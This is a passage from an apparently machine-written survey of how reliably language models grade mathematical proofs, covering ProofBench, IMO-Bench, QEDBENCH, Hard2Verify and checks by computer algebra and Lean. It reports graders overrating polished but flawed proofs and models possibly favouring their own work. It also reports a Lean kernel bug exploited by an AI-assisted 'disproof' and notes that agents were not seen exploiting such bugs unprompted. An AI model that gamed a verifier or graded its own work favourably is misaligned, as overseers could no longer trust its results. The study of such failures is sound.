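which is positive only if p is greater than 22.8 ÷ (15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%. Across the four models, this break-even point ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%. An evaluator that checks every step also gets many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, a run of five sound steps gets through without a flag only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time.

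### ProofGrader

Ma and colleagues tested which materials a proof grader needs. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and experts with a strong competition background marked all 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts independently marked 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point for 87.5% of these.

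The team then had six models grade the same proofs in four settings. The table shows the average gap, in points, between each model's grades and the experts'.

| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
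| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. Five of the six were more accurate with the scheme alone than with both, and only o3 did better with both. Without either, o3's scores were too high by 0.92 points on average, and with both its average bias almost disappeared.

Much of that excess credit went to bad proofs. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. One proof by o3 relied on an inequality that does not always hold. The o3 grader found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, but without them it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. In 16 of the 20 cases where the scores from the two settings differed most, the proof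 had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error.

ProofGrader, the team's final system, is o3 with both materials and the flexible points-based instructions. It grades each proof five times and takes the median. This cut the average error from 0.98 for a typical single run to 0.93, and put 77.7% of its grades within one point of the experts'. By that measure, it still agrees with the experts less than they agree with each other, although the figure for the experts covers only the proofs that two of them marked. More elaborate procedures did little to help o3. In one, o3 gave a verdict and a list of errors before grading, and its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.07.

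Two features of the study may make the grader look more accurate than it is. The experts and the grader used the same marking schemes, so some of their agreement may come from how those schemes allocate points. When o3 used a new scheme, written by the same model from the same instructions, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. The experts could also consult a model's assessment before settling on a grade, which may have moved some of their grades closer to the model's.

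### Where ProofGrader goes wrong

ProofGrader gave at least two points too many to 10.8% of the proofs and at least two too few to 12.2%. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs it had misgraded most severely or most often, and found that the grades that were too high had different causes from those that were too low.

ProofGrader was too generous to proofs that looked complete. Some had the sections and lemmas that the marking scheme suggested, but their central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as small omissions. DeepSeek-R1 based one proof on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. Counterexamples refute this, so the whole argument fails, but ProofGrader gave partial credit as if only a justification were missing. ProofGrader also gave points for elaborate arguments with gaps. One by Gemini used paths and heights but never checked that the paths don't cross,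 which the argument requires.

ProofGrader often gave its harshest grades to proofs that began badly. In one, DeepSeek-R1 made false claims, then started again and produced a valid argument. A human marker would grade the final argument, but ProofGrader lowered the grade for the early errors. Sometimes it penalised one flaw twice, by withholding the points for several items and then deducting more for a major error. It could also be too strict about details. When o3 mislabelled a point in a geometry proof, ProofGrader treated everything that depended on that point as unproved.

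ProofGrader misgraded 28.9% of the proofs by o3, the model it is built on, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two models. Ma and colleagues suggest a bias connected with grading its own model's work. This is not simple favouritism, because in a single run with the same materials, o3 graded its own proofs 0.37 points too low on average. Another possible reason is that o3 was the best solver of the three and wrote more proofs that deserved a middling grade, which are harder to grade than hopeless ones. On proofs by two much weaker models, most of which deserved 0, ProofGrader's average error was only 0.43.

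Gemini 2.5 Pro seems more likely to be favouring its own proofs. It overrated them by 1.42 points on average, compared with 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1's, and slightly underrated o3's. DeepSeek-R1 overrated its own proofs by 0.99 points, but it overrated Gemini's by almost as much.

### Ranking models and grading single proofs

Luong and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model's grades can replace experts' grades when comparing solvers. Their IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, includes 30 basic and 30 advanced proof problems. Fourteen publicly available systems attempted all 60, and human experts and a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro both marked all 840 proofs.

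Across systems, the correlation between the experts' average grade and the grader's average grade was 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages lie exactly on a rising straight line. For 170 internal systems that the team built while preparing for the 2025 Olympiad, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced set.

These figures are weaker evidence about any single grade. When a system's 30 grades are averaged, a false acceptance can cancel out a false rejection. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant bias, so a grader that gave every proof exactly one point too many would still have a correlation of 1.

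IMO-GradingBench is a harder test, made up of 1,000 proofs with human grades. The model sees only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate of five models, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. An advanced version of Gemini had the smallest average error, 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7. Even a model that sorted every proof correctly would have an average error of 3.9%, because each category is converted to a single grade, while the experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

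Luong and colleagues say these results are so much weaker than the correlations because the test scores each proof separately and because it withholds the reference solution and the guidelines. Their figures don't show how much each reason contributes to the difference.

Even with the extra material, their grader makes some serious mistakes. It missed an error in one solution, which used A ≥ B and A ≥ C to conclude that B ≥ C. By the same logic, 5 ≥ 1 and 5 ≥ 3 would imply 1 ≥ 3. The grader also failed a largely correct proof that used a method its guidelines did not cover. The proof's main lemma lacked a condition that was easy to supply, and a human expert gave the proof 6 out of 7. For this reason, Luong and colleagues based their main results on human grades, and they recommend that people check the grader's verdicts on individual proofs.

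### Cheap graders and disputed verdicts

If a model is to replace expensive experts, its cost matters too. Grayzel gave five models the same 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, this time with a reference solution for each, and compared their pass-or-fail verdicts with the human grades. Three of the models were cheap and had public weights.

| Grader | Agreement with humans | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
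| GPT-OSS-120B (cheap) | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (cheap) | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B (cheap) | 79.5% | $0.71 |

The top four models scored too close together to rank, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. But two of the cheap models graded at least roughly as well as the expensive ones, at a small fraction of the price. A grader that has a reference solution may not need to be one of the strongest models available.

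Grayzel then ran the three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs and passed a proof only if all three passed it. This rule disagreed with the human verdict on 121 proofs, accepting 45 that humans had failed and rejecting 76 that humans had passed. It accepted 78% of the 341 proofs that humans had passed and rejected 93% of the rest. Humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs it accepted.

In 32 of the 45 false acceptances, the human grade was a 4 or 5, just below a pass, and the models could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A model that would otherwise have given a proof a 5 had to choose between 1, which fails it, and 6, which passes it. The other 13 proofs had human grades of 3 or lower, so rounding is less likely to explain why the models passed them.

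To find out who was right, Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any of the earlier grades.

| Type of dispute | Proofs regraded | GPT-5.5 agreed with the cheap models | GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models passed, humans failed | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Models failed, humans passed | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 22 |

A near-even split suggests that many of these disputes were close calls. GPT-5.5 typically followed the argument, accepted its outline, and then based its grade on one technical question, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Human markers have to make the same kind of decision. But GPT-5.5 is another language model given the same prompt and four grades, so its agreement with the cheap models doesn't show that the humans were wrong. The regrade covered only proofs on which the models and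 the humans disagreed, so it also can't reveal flaws that both missed.

### Mistakes in published papers

Mathematicians have also used models to look for mistakes in published papers, and some of the flagged mistakes were real. This use suits a fallible grader, because an expert can read the flagged step and discard the flag if it is wrong. But confirmed mistakes reveal little about how many others the model missed. To measure that, researchers need papers or solutions whose errors they already know, like the 100 flawed solutions in Theron's test.

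## The case that model graders accept too much flawed work

Critics of model grading argue that graders accept solutions too readily, and that overall agreement with experts hides this when most solutions are sound. They also argue that graders are least reliable where errors are subtle. A strong solver rarely writes an obviously broken proof. The error may be a single missing case in the middle, and the flawed proof still has definitions, lemmas and a confident conclusion, just like a sound one, so a grader that responds to how well a proof reads will pass both.

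The main evidence comes from *QEDBENCH*, which covers university mathematics, and *Hard2Verify*, which covers competition problems.

### Seven graders and 48 experts

*QEDBENCH* has 272 proof problems from ten branches of mathematics, at upper-undergraduate to early graduate level. Five models attempted every problem: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. Forty-eight experts, all with PhD-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Where possible, two experts worked on each problem and a third settled disagreements.

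A complete proof gets a mark of 1. A proof with a small oversight, such as a missing edge case, gets 0.9, and one with an isolated minor error gets 0.75. Marks of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 are for increasingly serious failures. Only 0.9 and 1 count as a pass, so a proof can pass with a minor point unexplained, but not with a real error.

Seven models then marked the same proofs, using two marking schemes for each problem. The expert scheme lets solvers use standard graduate-level theorems and skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course scheme penalises solvers for using advanced theorems without deriving them. For example, it forbids advanced spectral graph theory in a problem about finding a path through a well-connected graph. The experts used only the expert scheme.

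Every grader passed a large share of the proofs that the experts had failed, even with the stricter course scheme:

| Grader (course scheme) | Agreement with experts | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7% | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 41.5% | 7.9% |
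| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 72.1% | 3.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the experts at rates only three percentage points apart, but Llama passed about twice as many of the flawed proofs. The rates are close because the experts had passed 67.7% of the proofs, and Llama rarely fails a sound one.

A grader's overall pass rate can be misleading too. With the expert scheme, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other grader. Out of 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly fails 12.3% of the 677 and wrongly passes 39.6% of the 323, so it passes 594 sound proofs and 128 flawed ones, or 722 in all. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in the total, but 18% of the proofs it passes are flawed. For Llama 4 Maverick, which passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs with this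 scheme, the share is 27%. That is only slightly better than accepting every proof without grading, which would give 32%.

The course scheme reduced false acceptances only slightly, from 38.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5.2 Pro and from 74.8% to 72.1% for Llama. The researchers conclude that a grader's default behaviour mostly overrides its instructions. They also point out that the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. That comparison is weak evidence because the experts never used the course scheme, so a grader that followed it perfectly would also have moved away from their marks.

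### Inflation by branch of mathematics

The experts' average mark was 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. All four models averaged higher, with GPT-5.2 Pro at 0.830, Gemini 3 Pro at 0.855, Qwen 2.5 Max at 0.878 and Llama 4 Maverick at 0.901. This inflation, between 0.035 and 0.106, is modest.

It was much larger in some branches. The worst single-branch figures were +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, +0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen and Llama had their worst figures in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement.

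In other branches, some graders were harsher than the experts. In complex analysis, Grok 4's marks were on average 0.15 lower than the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower. The researchers suggest that the experts accepted routine steps without a full derivation, while the graders did not. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were also slightly too harsh in algorithms. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks were the closest to the experts' across the widest range of branches, but all seven graders accepted some flawed solutions.

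The researchers think that arguments about discrete structures easily mislead graders. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that scores can be inflated more where the proofs are worse. A grader that gave every proof full marks would show the most inflation in the branches with the worst proofs, whatever the subject. In combinatorics, the experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, which left plenty of room for inflation. Where almost every proof deserves full marks, nearly any grading error will be a mark that is too low. The combinatorics pass rates are also all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a small sample of about 11 problems.

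### False claims that graders missed

The experts judged that a few of the problems asked for a proof of a false statement. No valid proof exists for these problems, so they should be a good test of whether a grader checks the mathematics.

One of them concerns K[x, y], the ring of polynomials in x and y with coefficients from a field K, such as the rational numbers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof included the false claim that K[x, y] is a principal ideal domain. An ideal is a set of polynomials closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial, and in a principal ideal domain every ideal consists of the multiples of one element. The ideal (x, y), which consists of the polynomials with no constant term, is not the set of multiples of any one polynomial. Such a polynomial would have to divide both x and y, so it would be a nonzero constant, but then its multiples would include every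 polynomial.

The expert gave this proof 0 because the statement was false and the solver had not noticed. Six of the seven graders gave it 0.9, and none of their comments mentions the false assertion about K[x, y]. Qwen 2.5 Max criticised the proof for not stating that factorisation in K[x, y] is unique, although the expert quoted the solver stating this.

But it may be wrong to call the statement false. According to the graders' comments, the statement is that treating a polynomial p and all its multiples as zero gives an integral domain exactly when p is irreducible. (In an integral domain, two nonzero elements never multiply to zero.) This is true for every p except p = 0. Unique factorisation is enough to prove it, without a principal ideal domain, and Smith (2023) gives the standard proof that polynomial rings like K[x, y] have unique factorisation. The solver's error is therefore real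 but easy to repair. An isolated error like this would earn 0.75 on the benchmark's scale, so the expert's 0 looks harsh, but the graders' 0.9 is still too high.

The other case is clearer. A spanning tree of a graph connects all its vertices without forming a cycle, and a minimum spanning tree has the smallest possible total weight. Solvers had to prove that a graph has only one minimum spanning tree if and only if two conditions hold:

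1. However the vertices are divided into two groups, one edge between the groups is lighter than all the others.
2. In every cycle, one edge is heavier than all the others.

Either condition guarantees a unique tree, but a graph can have a unique tree without meeting them. For example, three vertices in a row, joined by two edges of weight 1, have only one spanning tree. But separating the middle vertex from the other two leaves two equally light edges between the groups, which violates condition 1.

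Claude Sonnet 4.5 "proved" the statement anyway. The expert gave this proof 0, while Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave it 0.5 or 0.75.

GPT-5 Pro correctly identified the statement as false and gave a valid counterexample to condition 1. It then wrongly claimed that condition 2 alone is equivalent to having a unique minimum spanning tree. Suppose a central vertex is joined to three others by edges of weight 1, and those three are joined to one another by edges of weight 2. The only minimum spanning tree consists of the three lighter edges, but the outer triangle violates condition 2 because its three edges are equally heavy. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 all accepted the false claim and gave the proof 0.75.

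The expert gave the proof only 0.25 because its replacement theorem was false, so the graders' marks were too generous. *QEDBENCH* instead presents those marks as graders punishing a solver for telling the truth, because some of the comments object that the solver did not prove the statement as given. Gemini 3 Pro also gave a passing 0.9 to one of its own solutions that claimed condition 2 was necessary.

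### Polish, error messages and irrelevant proofs

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation. The correlations are small, at 0.157 and 0.169, so notation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in their marks. They also don't control for quality, and better proofs might contain more notation. But GPT-5.2 Pro's marks follow the experts' more closely and show no significant correlation with notation, which makes it less likely that quality explains the pattern.

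Some solver runs failed and returned only the problem and an error message. The experts gave these 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for "including the correct problem context and formatting". It also gave 0.25 to a proof about a completely different problem, while Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 all gave that proof 0. Marks this low raise a grader's average, but they are not false acceptances because the work still fails.

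### Step-by-step verdicts on competition problems

*Hard2Verify* tests whether graders can find faults in individual steps. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps and found 780 faulty. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no faulty steps.

The team tested 29 graders. GPT-5 did best, with a Balanced F1 of 85.8 on individual steps. The weaker graders failed in a consistent way: they passed almost everything. The two published averages show by how much. If a is a grader's balanced accuracy and f is its Balanced F1, then its true positive and true negative rates are

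a ± √(a(a − f)).

For the graders below, the higher rate is the true positive rate.

| Grader | Balanced F1 on steps | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 98% | 90% |

Steps that rest on an earlier error also count as faulty, which raises the figures in the right-hand column because a grader can catch the original error and still misjudge several later steps. Verdicts on whole solutions avoid this problem, since one flagged step is enough to fail a solution. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4 still passed about 41% of the flawed solutions and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about 84%.

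Pandit and colleagues examined some steps that Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, had wrongly accepted. In one, the solver showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at a single input and concluded that their coefficients matched. This doesn't follow, since x² and x are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials. In another, the solver wrote a number as a whole number m plus a remainder, then handled one case in which m is odd but left out a case in which m is even, so there was no incorrect line for Seed-OSS-36B to flag.

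There is also direct evidence that graders do worse when errors are harder to find. When asked to name the first faulty step, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, where older and weaker models wrote the solutions, and 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers.

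All these graders now have successors, but the newer models do not always score higher. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the original prompt and got a Balanced F1 of 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's. When they used their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 62.5% of the faulty steps.

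The low scores may partly reflect the new prompt, which asks for a list of defects. Any step the grader doesn't list counts as accepted. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the original prompt, but no more than about 69 in a single run with the new one. When the team combined three of the model's runs through a structured discussion, the score rose to 82.3, mostly because the combined runs caught more of the faulty steps. So some false acceptances are oversights that the same model can correct in another attempt.

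### Objections to the evidence

Defenders of model grading can reply that *QEDBENCH* tested older models under poor conditions. The prompt included a marking scheme but no reference solution, and the grader had to give its mark before writing any explanation. A model that doesn't reason privately before it answers, such as Llama 4 Maverick, therefore couldn't work through the proof first. The researchers also looked at runs in which graders could write an analysis. They report, without giving a rate, that the graders often described a serious flaw and still gave a generous mark.

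Graders do much better in some other studies. Grayzel combined three cheap models that had reference solutions, and together they rejected 93% of the proofs that human graders had failed. ProofGrader, which had both a reference solution and a marking scheme, was too harsh slightly more often than too generous. INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, collected expert verdicts on more than 5,000 model-written proofs from competitions and concluded that models are approaching human experts at judging whether proofs are correct. Graders commonly accept too much, but they can avoid this when they have good reference solutions or marking schemes.

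The experts' marks are also open to question. One expert called a solution about Venn diagrams "wrong" but gave it 0.75. On an algebra problem, three solutions got 0 because of a "problem with the problem statement", and GPT-5 Pro got 0 for saying the claim was false. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution to the same problem got 0.5.

Some of the experts' fails are close to passes. One problem asked for a proof that polynomials with integer coefficients and polynomials with real coefficients form rings with different structures. All five solutions got 0.75, which is a fail, although the expert called one of them "basically correct" and many of the complaints were about wording. The benchmark counts a grade of 0.9 for any of these proofs as a false acceptance, but a mathematician might well agree with that grade. If there are many such cases, the measured false acceptance rates are too high for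 every grader. Such cases can't explain why Llama 4 Maverick's rate is almost twice GPT-5.2 Pro's, because both graders were judged against the same expert marks.

Finally, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the first drafts of the marking schemes, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them before the experts revised them. The researchers tested whether graders favoured solvers from their own model family and found effects of at most 0.033, but GPT-5.2 Pro may still have found it easier to apply schemes it had drafted. Ma and colleagues found that o3 agreed less with experts when it used a different scheme from theirs, so sharing a scheme probably raises agreement. That would cast doubt on GPT-5.2 Pro's place at the top of the table, but it would also mean that graders are less reliable without such a scheme than *QEDBENCH* suggests.

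## The case for checking by computation or formal proof

A program that substitutes x = −5 into an equation doesn't use the solver's explanation, so polished writing can't affect the result. Supporters of this approach want every verdict to rest on a calculation or logical inference whose result doesn't depend on the solver's wording. A second language model doesn't meet that standard, because it may make the same mistakes as the solver. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that such a model is external to the solver but not independent of it.

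Substituting an answer back into the problem is the weakest of these checks, computer algebra is stronger, and a formal proof in a language such as Lean is the strongest. The stronger checks can cover more of a solution, but a language model usually now has to translate more of it into a form that a program can read first.

### Substitution

Substitution tests whether a proposed value satisfies the original condition, so it is good at catching false roots. Squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x + 2 = x², which has the roots 2 and −1. Putting −1 back into the original equation gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so −1 is not a solution.

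But substitution can't reveal a root that the solver never proposed. Suppose the problem is to solve

x² = 2x,

and the solver divides both sides by x to get x = 2. Substitution confirms this answer, since 2² = 2 × 2. The other solution, x = 0, disappeared when the solver divided by x, and the program has no reason to test it. Substitution shows that every proposed value is a solution, while a problem that asks for all solutions also requires every solution to be among the proposed values. Yin saw this happen when a system answered a = 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and the substitution check passed it.

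Testing a condition at sample points has a similar weakness, because an exception can lie between the points. In a run of 20 problems, Yin's system checked its final answers this way and accepted three wrong ones. In all three cases, the sample missed the value or gap that would have exposed the error.

### Computer algebra

A computer algebra library such as SymPy can solve x² = 2x and compare the full set of solutions, {0, 2}, with the solver's answer, {2}, which fails because the sets differ.

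The same method can test whether two lines of working are equivalent. In the flawed solution to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the line 2x + 7 = −5 has the solution −6, but the next line, 2x = −10, has the solution −5. To compare two expressions, the program subtracts one from the other and tests whether the result simplifies to zero.

This works only for problems that the software can solve completely. Yin recommends stating the range in advance, for example "polynomial equations of degree 4 or less with real coefficients", so that users can tell whether the guarantee applies. Equivalence can also be too strict a test. Squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x adds a root, but the step is legitimate if the solver discards the false root later. Algebra also can't show whether the solver started from the right equation. If the solver misreads a word problem, every later line can still be equivalent to the one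 before.

### Lean

Lean can check arguments that go well beyond algebra, such as proofs by induction or proofs that some object exists. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every inference. The proof can cite results from the library mathlib, which contained nearly 300,000 theorems by October 2026, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

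Translating proofs into formal language used to be far too slow for routine grading. Hales estimates that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Language models have made translation much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its system had generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

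The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

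Lean's defences have improved since then. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, assuming that set theory is. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. A grader that uses Lean is much more likely to make a mistake when translating the solution into Lean than to accept a false proof because of a bug.

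### Accurate checks of the wrong subproblems

Yin's main experiment in mathematics shows that accurate checks can fail to help. A language model splits a problem into subproblems and solves them, SymPy checks the results, and the model combines them into a final answer. The system has nine types of check, including one for whether a value is a root and one for whether a solution set is complete. The checks were correct in all 42 unit tests, small cases with known results. Yet on a set of 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time.

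Yin blames the way the model split the problems, which often gave SymPy the wrong subproblem to check. Suppose the task is to find the values of a for which x² + ax + 1 = 0 has two different real roots. The correct condition is a² − 4 > 0. If the model instead uses SymPy to check its solution of a² − 4 ≥ 0, SymPy will correctly confirm that solution, and the final answer will wrongly include a = 2 and a = −2.

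The checks did catch some errors. In one case the system's final answer was the interval [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. Yin calls this a tampered answer, meaning that the error enters when the model combines its results, so checks on individual steps can't find it. A check on the final answer caught it, and the system corrected it. Another check caught a wrong discriminant, 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4.

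Since the bare model solved every problem, the checks could not improve its score, and the experiment can't show whether they would help on harder problems. Yin also tested only one family of models, wrote the unit tests, and did not measure how often the checks raised false alarms. But the results show that a perfect score on unit tests is weak evidence about the system that uses the checks.

### Magenta

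Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, built a system that takes a problem in ordinary language and tries to return an answer with a Lean proof. It works as follows:

1. A solver writes an informal solution and a final answer.
2. A second model, the formaliser, writes a Lean statement that combines the problem with the proposed answer. Lean tests whether the statement is well formed.
3. A statement judge, also a language model, decides whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem and answer.
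4. Another model, the prover, writes a Lean proof based on the informal solution, and Lean checks it.
5. If the proof fails, an error judge decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. The solver then starts again or the prover repairs the code.

Magenta answered all 93 problems from three competitions correctly when it used K2-Horizon-7B, a small open model, as the solver. The solver alone answered 74.2% correctly, but it had only one attempt at each problem, while Magenta could use up to 32 solutions and thousands of proofs.

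One problem is to count the functions from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself that return every element to its starting place after six applications. The solver misread six as seven and answered 1. The formaliser kept the six, so its statement paired the right problem with the wrong answer. The statement judge accepted it because its instructions are to compare meanings, not to correct the answer. The prover then wrote a proof about seven applications, which did not match the accepted statement. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the solver's next attempt gave the correct answer, 396.

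If the formaliser had also written seven, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of an answer that was wrong for the original problem. With seven applications the answer is 1, because only the function that leaves every element in place works.

Leang and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure happens by removing the statement judge and accepting the first well-formed statement. On the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, this version produced 11 Lean-checked answers, 5 of which were wrong. Of the 5 proofs behind those wrong answers, 3 established a weaker claim or one with the answer built in, 1 left out an essential part of the problem, and 1 mistranslated the geometry. With the judge and the same limited computing budget, the system produced 19 checked answers, all correct.

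In a separate audit of the formaliser's output on these problems, Lean rejected about a third of the statements, and the judge rejected 67% of those that passed. The judge's perfect record on the 19 answers is encouraging, but the sample is small. If one checked answer in ten were wrong, 19 correct answers in a row would still occur about 14% of the time. The test also checks only the answers, so it would miss an unfaithful statement that happened to contain the right one. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate", because Lean guarantees the proof but only a model checks that the statement matches the problem.

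### From judging proofs to judging statements

With formal checking, the model generally has to judge the statement instead of the proof. This is often worthwhile, because a statement can be far shorter than its proof. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines of Lean to state, while Anthropic's proof of it took 13 million lines.

Even a short statement can be wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that claims aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without anyone noticing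 the mistake.

Some statements are also very long. A Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's 26 exceptional cases.

A reader also has to check which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result.

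A grader needs more than a faithful Lean statement of the theorem, because the Lean proof may differ from the solver's. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their faulty proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. A grader that passed the solution because Lean accepted the translation would wrongly accept the faulty proof. Computer algebra would catch this error easily, since the solver's product expands to x³ + x² − x − 1.

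One remedy is to translate each step separately, as *LeanPRM* does, but each translation must then be compared with the original step. *FaithformBench* (2026) includes a test set for this comparison, made up of single reasoning steps with Lean translations from four specialised models. Another is to compare the two proofs at the end. Leang and colleagues did this for the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, adding a model that judged whether the Lean proof covered the whole informal solution. Both remedies again rely on a model to read the solver's prose.

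### Lean and the major AI proofs of 2026

Several major AI-written proofs of 2026 came with Lean versions. One was OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean in November, and Breitner reports that the community used con-leche to check it.

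A difference between the Lean proof and the written one matters less when the main question is whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in the Navier–Stokes work. For example, the bound in one of the paper's lemmas uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they want the written proof to go through ordinary peer review.

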